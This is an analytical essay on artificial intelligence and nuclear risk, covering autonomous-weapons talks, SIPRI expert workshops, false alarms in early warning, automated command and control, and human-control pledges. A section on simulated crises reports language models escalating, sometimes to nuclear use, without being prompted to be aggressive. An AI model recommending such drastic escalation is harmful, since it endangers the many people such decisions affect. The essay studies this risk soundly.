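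In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC called the coming review conference a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations. At the conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules.

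Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked them, while activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States. The convention works by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that the other 127 support. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Unlike in 2021, governments have an agreed text to work from, but they have not agreed to turn it into law.

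Talks on other military uses of AI continue separately. On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution mandating dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Blanchard and Bruun note that states have not yet agreed, in these UN talks or in REAIM, on what policy outcome they want. South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against spreading the work on autonomous weapons across several forums. In September, Panama said the experts' group should meet for no more than five days if its next mandate merely repeated the last one.

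## Expert workshops and technical reviews on AI and nuclear risk

Boulanin led a two-year project that relied heavily on specialists' judgement, because SIPRI could not catalogue the secret software in nuclear forces as it had catalogued autonomous weapons. SIPRI held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and a fourth in New York that brought the regions together. At the workshops, AI experts met scholars and practitioners who worked on arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, funded the project.

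Boulanin edited the Euro-Atlantic volume of SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), which collects the views of 14 experts. Saalman's volume on East Asia followed in October 2019, and Petr Topychkanov's on South Asia in April 2020. In June 2020, Boulanin and colleagues synthesized the work in the report that Smith cited five years later. They asked what AI could do for nuclear forces, how much nuclear-armed states were investing in it, how it might affect stability in different regions, and how governments could reduce the risks.

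Participants and authors came from 18 countries and Taiwan, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. North Korea's absence matters because participants repeatedly cited it as their example of an insecure state that might adopt unsafe software too early.

In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues expected nuclear-armed states to adopt AI slowly, and thought its effects would depend on the balance of power between rivals. If a dominant power improves its forces with AI, a weaker one may doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack. If the weaker one catches up, both can retaliate again and neither gains by striking first. Fear of an opponent's AI can also do damage before any new system exists, because a government cannot see its opponent's software and may plan for the worst. But they found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, and thought political tension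 and poor communication would matter at least as much.

A workshop can identify mechanisms that a single researcher would miss, but it cannot establish how often a secret system fails or how a leader would behave with ten minutes to decide. One Russian expert said that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert guard against them by checking each warning through several systems. Others doubted that every state had the money or the will to do so, and no participant could settle the matter with a record of failures. Agreement among participants adds little evidence, because people who rely on the same published literature share its gaps. When SIPRI released the report, Boulanin said that answers about when and how states would adopt AI for nuclear purposes could "only be speculative".

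### Early warning

Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches. Their software has traditionally followed rules that engineers wrote. Machine-learning software instead finds patterns in large numbers of examples. It could detect an unusual movement of troops or weapons, or connect scattered pieces of intelligence, and so give commanders more time and a better understanding of the situation.

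The software could also mislead its operators. They may accept what it tells them without checking (automation bias), or be unable to work out in time why an alarm has sounded. An enemy could also feed the system false data. Operators who distrust the software may ignore a correct reading. Boulanin and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of too little trust. They attribute two friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003 to operators who could not regain a grasp of the situation quickly enough.

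The United States had two serious false alarms of its own before the Petrov incident. On 9 November 1979, computers at three command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. The crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, and the whole North American interceptor force went on alert. Senior officers looked at the raw data from satellites and radars, found no attack and cancelled the alert. A software simulation of a Soviet attack had somehow entered the live display. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another alarm, in which the displayed number of incoming missiles kept changing. Both times, people could check the display against separate data.

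Better software would reduce such errors, but there would still be a limit to how far anyone should trust an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a system assesses a million sets of sensor readings, one of which comes from a real attack. If its sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and mistakes only one harmless reading in a thousand for an attack, it will still produce about 1,000 false alarms. The table shows what happens if the system sounds an alarm only when two or three independent sensors of the same quality agree.

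| Sensors that must agree | Expected false alarms | Chance of detecting the attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 1,000 | 99% | About 0.1% |
| Two | About 1 | 98% | About 50% |
| Three | About 0.001 | 97% | About 99.9% |

Each extra sensor makes an alarm far more believable but slightly raises the chance of missing an attack. The gain in credibility depends on the sensors making their mistakes independently. Two programs trained on the same data may misread the same cloud, in which case the second adds almost nothing. The 2020 report therefore recommends more than one type of sensor, with different pattern-recognition algorithms, and trained people to verify the result.

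A government that fears a surprise attack may not accept the risk of missing one. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that fear of overlooking a stealthy or very precise strike can push states to adopt more AI, faster. Such a government may set its system to sound the alarm on weaker evidence. A political crisis would make this worse, because officers who already expect an attack will believe an alarm more readily, even though the sensors are no better than before.

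### Command and control

In 1985, the Soviet Union partly automated the decision to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Its Perimetr system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker if three conditions were met: someone had switched the system on, a nuclear weapon had struck Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff was dead.

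Perimetr was meant to be stabilising. Leaders who trusted it did not need to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. An enemy also had less to gain from killing them. In August 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the article "America needs a 'Dead Hand'" that the United States should automate its nuclear command and control with AI.

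Participants in SIPRI's workshops rejected full automation because they thought it morally wrong and expected it to make accidental nuclear war much more likely. The Soviet Perimetr system also gives reason for doubt. It was designed to act only after a nuclear explosion, which is much harder to mistake than a radar signal, and it still left the last step to people. A machine that responded to warnings would be exposed to all the false alarms described above. The deterrent argument for automation does not require machine learning either. Boulanin and colleagues point out that ordinary rule-based software could automate command and control further and is easier to predict.

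Some uses of AI could reduce nuclear risk. AI could help defend command networks against cyberattacks, and long-endurance drones could relay orders if satellites failed. Leaders who expect to stay in contact with their forces have less reason to launch nuclear weapons early.

The 2020 report suggests that states could prohibit fully automated nuclear command and control, which no agreement currently does. Inspectors would have to read the code to verify compliance, and no nuclear power is likely to let them. States could still adopt the ban without inspections, as they did when they banned biological weapons in 1972.

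### Delivery systems

Ballistic missiles already fly to their targets without human help, but an autonomous nuclear drone can remain at large with a warhead on board for longer. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle, reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres and can dive to 1,000 metres. Operators cannot reliably steer a vehicle by radio at such depths, so it has to navigate autonomously. In February 2024 President Vladimir Putin said its tests were almost complete.

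Nuclear-armed drones could stabilise relations between rivals if they convinced a state that some of its forces would survive a first strike and get past missile defences. Drones may also be easier to recall than missiles, which would give leaders time to change their minds. But a drone that had lost contact could not receive a recall order. It could also malfunction, or an enemy could deceive its sensors, and its owner might not find out until too late. Boulanin and colleagues reported that Euro-Atlantic experts did not expect Western states to field nuclear-armed, fully autonomous vehicles in the air or under water. They found Russia's position ambiguous, because its leaders spoke of keeping people in control while developing Poseidon.

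### Conventional forces that threaten nuclear ones

Smith worried that quantum sensors might expose submarines. The literature behind the 2020 report often described a similar fear about AI, that large numbers of cheap underwater drones might find and follow missile submarines. Naval specialists were extremely sceptical, because the ocean is vast and water distorts the signals that sensors need. They took a narrower version more seriously, in which drones watch the straits and channels that submarines must pass through. This would matter most to China, France, India and the United Kingdom, which have few missile submarines.

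In a further assessment published by SIPRI in June 2025, Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the forces of the most advanced nuclear powers to remain survivable in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy many hardened, scattered or hidden targets almost at once. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, could become more vulnerable, and these states might respond by building more weapons or preparing to launch sooner. AI could also help a weaker state, for instance by improving its air defences or hiding its launchers more effectively, but an opponent might see those improvements as preparation for an attack.

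India struck several Pakistani bases in May 2025, including Nur Khan, which is close to the country's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that India used BrahMos cruise missiles with AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see a strong incentive for Pakistan to use AI to respond faster.

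The case is good evidence that leaders can have too little time to decide, but weaker evidence about AI, because the missile's speed and the short distance between the two countries would have left Pakistan little time whatever software guided it. Faster analysis by Pakistan would also help little if no sensor can tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one in flight. As in 2025, an exchange of airstrikes in February 2019 stayed conventional, with no reported change in either country's nuclear alert level.

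Uncrewed vehicles can also cause confusion. A participant in the SIPRI workshops imagined an underwater drone from a non-nuclear ally of the United States drifting out of control towards Murmansk, a major Russian naval base. In this scenario, Russia detects an unknown object and puts its forces on alert, and the United States, unaware that its ally has lost a drone, does the same. In a real incident in December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later without serious damage to relations. That outcome is somewhat reassuring, as losing a machine does less political damage than losing a crew, but neither country was on nuclear alert at the time.

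### What the later reviews revised

The 2020 report said that nuclear-armed states would use recent advances in AI, and that only when and how remained open. Chernavskikh was more cautious in his September 2024 review for SIPRI, writing that military adoption "should not be seen as inevitable". He found that all nine nuclear-armed states were interested in advanced AI, but mostly for supporting tasks rather than the weapons themselves. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States were studying how AI could process sonar data to track Chinese submarines faster. India planned 50 surveillance satellites equipped with AI. Branches of the US military were trying out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for summarising text and for wargames.

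Chernavskikh saw several obstacles to bringing such systems into nuclear forces. The models could invent facts, and nobody could trace in detail how they reached an answer. Attackers could corrupt their training data, and defences against this often made the software worse at spotting new threats. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry gave similar reasons for caution about AI in the country's Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese defence experts also saw untrustworthy software as an obstacle. This agreement is more persuasive than a Western consensus alone would be, because the Russian and Chinese writers have no obvious interest in making their own forces look backward.

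AI models have become far more capable since 2024, so some of these obstacles may be smaller now. The lack of data will be harder to overcome, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and nuclear crises have been rare. Engineers can simulate crises, but the software would then learn the engineers' assumptions about how leaders behave.

Chernavskikh and Palayer turned to AI outside nuclear systems. An ordinary decision support system can describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend a response. They argue that software is better at predictions that follow physical laws, such as where a missile will land, than at inferring what an opponent intends. But intentions matter most when a government is deciding whether a conventional raid is the start of something worse. If several agencies give their leaders similar machine-generated assessments, the leaders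 could mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

The danger also depends on how a state organises its forces. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, while China and India have traditionally stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. That difference may be shrinking. A retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that his country could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed, and Su and colleagues cite American claims that China is moving towards launch on warning. They add that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. Such a change would increase nuclear risk even if the computers involved used only rule-based software.

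### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated conflicts. In each run, copies of a single model governed eight fictional countries and chose their actions turn by turn. All five models escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

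Chernavskikh and Palayer cite this experiment as evidence that language models often made more escalatory choices than human participants. But the experiment had no human participants, so it supports the claim that models made escalatory choices, but not that they did so more often than people. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that biased training data or a lack of moral restraint might explain the results, but acknowledge that the models are too opaque for anyone to know.

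The models in the experiment are now old, and they were playing a game with nothing at stake, so the results cannot be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. They show that a model can recommend drastic action without being instructed to be aggressive. This matters because armed forces already use language models in wargames, and planners who learn from such games could pick up the model's tendencies long before anyone consults it in a crisis. Researchers would have to put officers and models through the same scenarios to find out whether the models' advice is worse than a human adviser's, and then test what officers decide when given a model's advice.

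### Is human control over launch enough?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in a joint paper in 2022. China's president, Xi Jinping, and then US president Joe Biden stressed the need for human control when they met in November 2024. Pakistan endorsed the outcome document of that year's REAIM summit, which calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have not taken a clear official position, according to Su and colleagues.

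Smith drew a red line against letting AI make the launch decision but did not specify who would judge the warning. The 2022 joint paper goes further by covering actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A false alarm informs such a decision, so the wording could extend to the officer in the warning centre. But the states have not fully specified which actions people must perform. One government could require an officer to examine the raw data, while another could require only that someone press a button after reading the computer's conclusion.

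In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) had already urged governments in March to look beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and set guidelines on how far to integrate AI. The October report calls on nuclear-armed states to identify the features of AI that they find destabilising, specify human oversight for each nuclear function and agree on standards for safety and testing. It favours modest goals that states could reach soon.

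A pledge on launch is still worth having because it rules out the most dangerous design and would be awkward for a government to retract. But it does little to prevent automation bias. The officers of 1979 avoided that bias because they had separate data, the authority to doubt the display and enough time to use both. A stronger pledge would guarantee those conditions. The 2020 report comes close to proposing one when it recommends that states never base a launch decision on a single source and that they keep the people who run warning systems separate from those who authorise a launch.

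### The China–USA talks

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in 2026, in Beijing in May and in Washington on 24 September. In their November essay for SIPRI, Saalman and Su report that in Washington the two sides prioritized a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for a technical dialogue. Trade officials and company executives played a larger part in the 2026 summits than in Xi's earlier meetings with Biden, which diplomats had dominated. Saalman and Su think this change allowed the two sides to discuss more concrete mechanisms.

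Companies know how their models fail, so their presence could make a technical dialogue more useful, but they do not run missile-warning centres. If the hotline covers only civilian systems, or if messages have to pass through a trade ministry, it may help the two countries learn from an accident but will not help an officer who has only minutes to explain one. The talks also include only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, so the hotline would not help if, for example, an ally's drone went astray off Murmansk and Washington needed to call Moscow.
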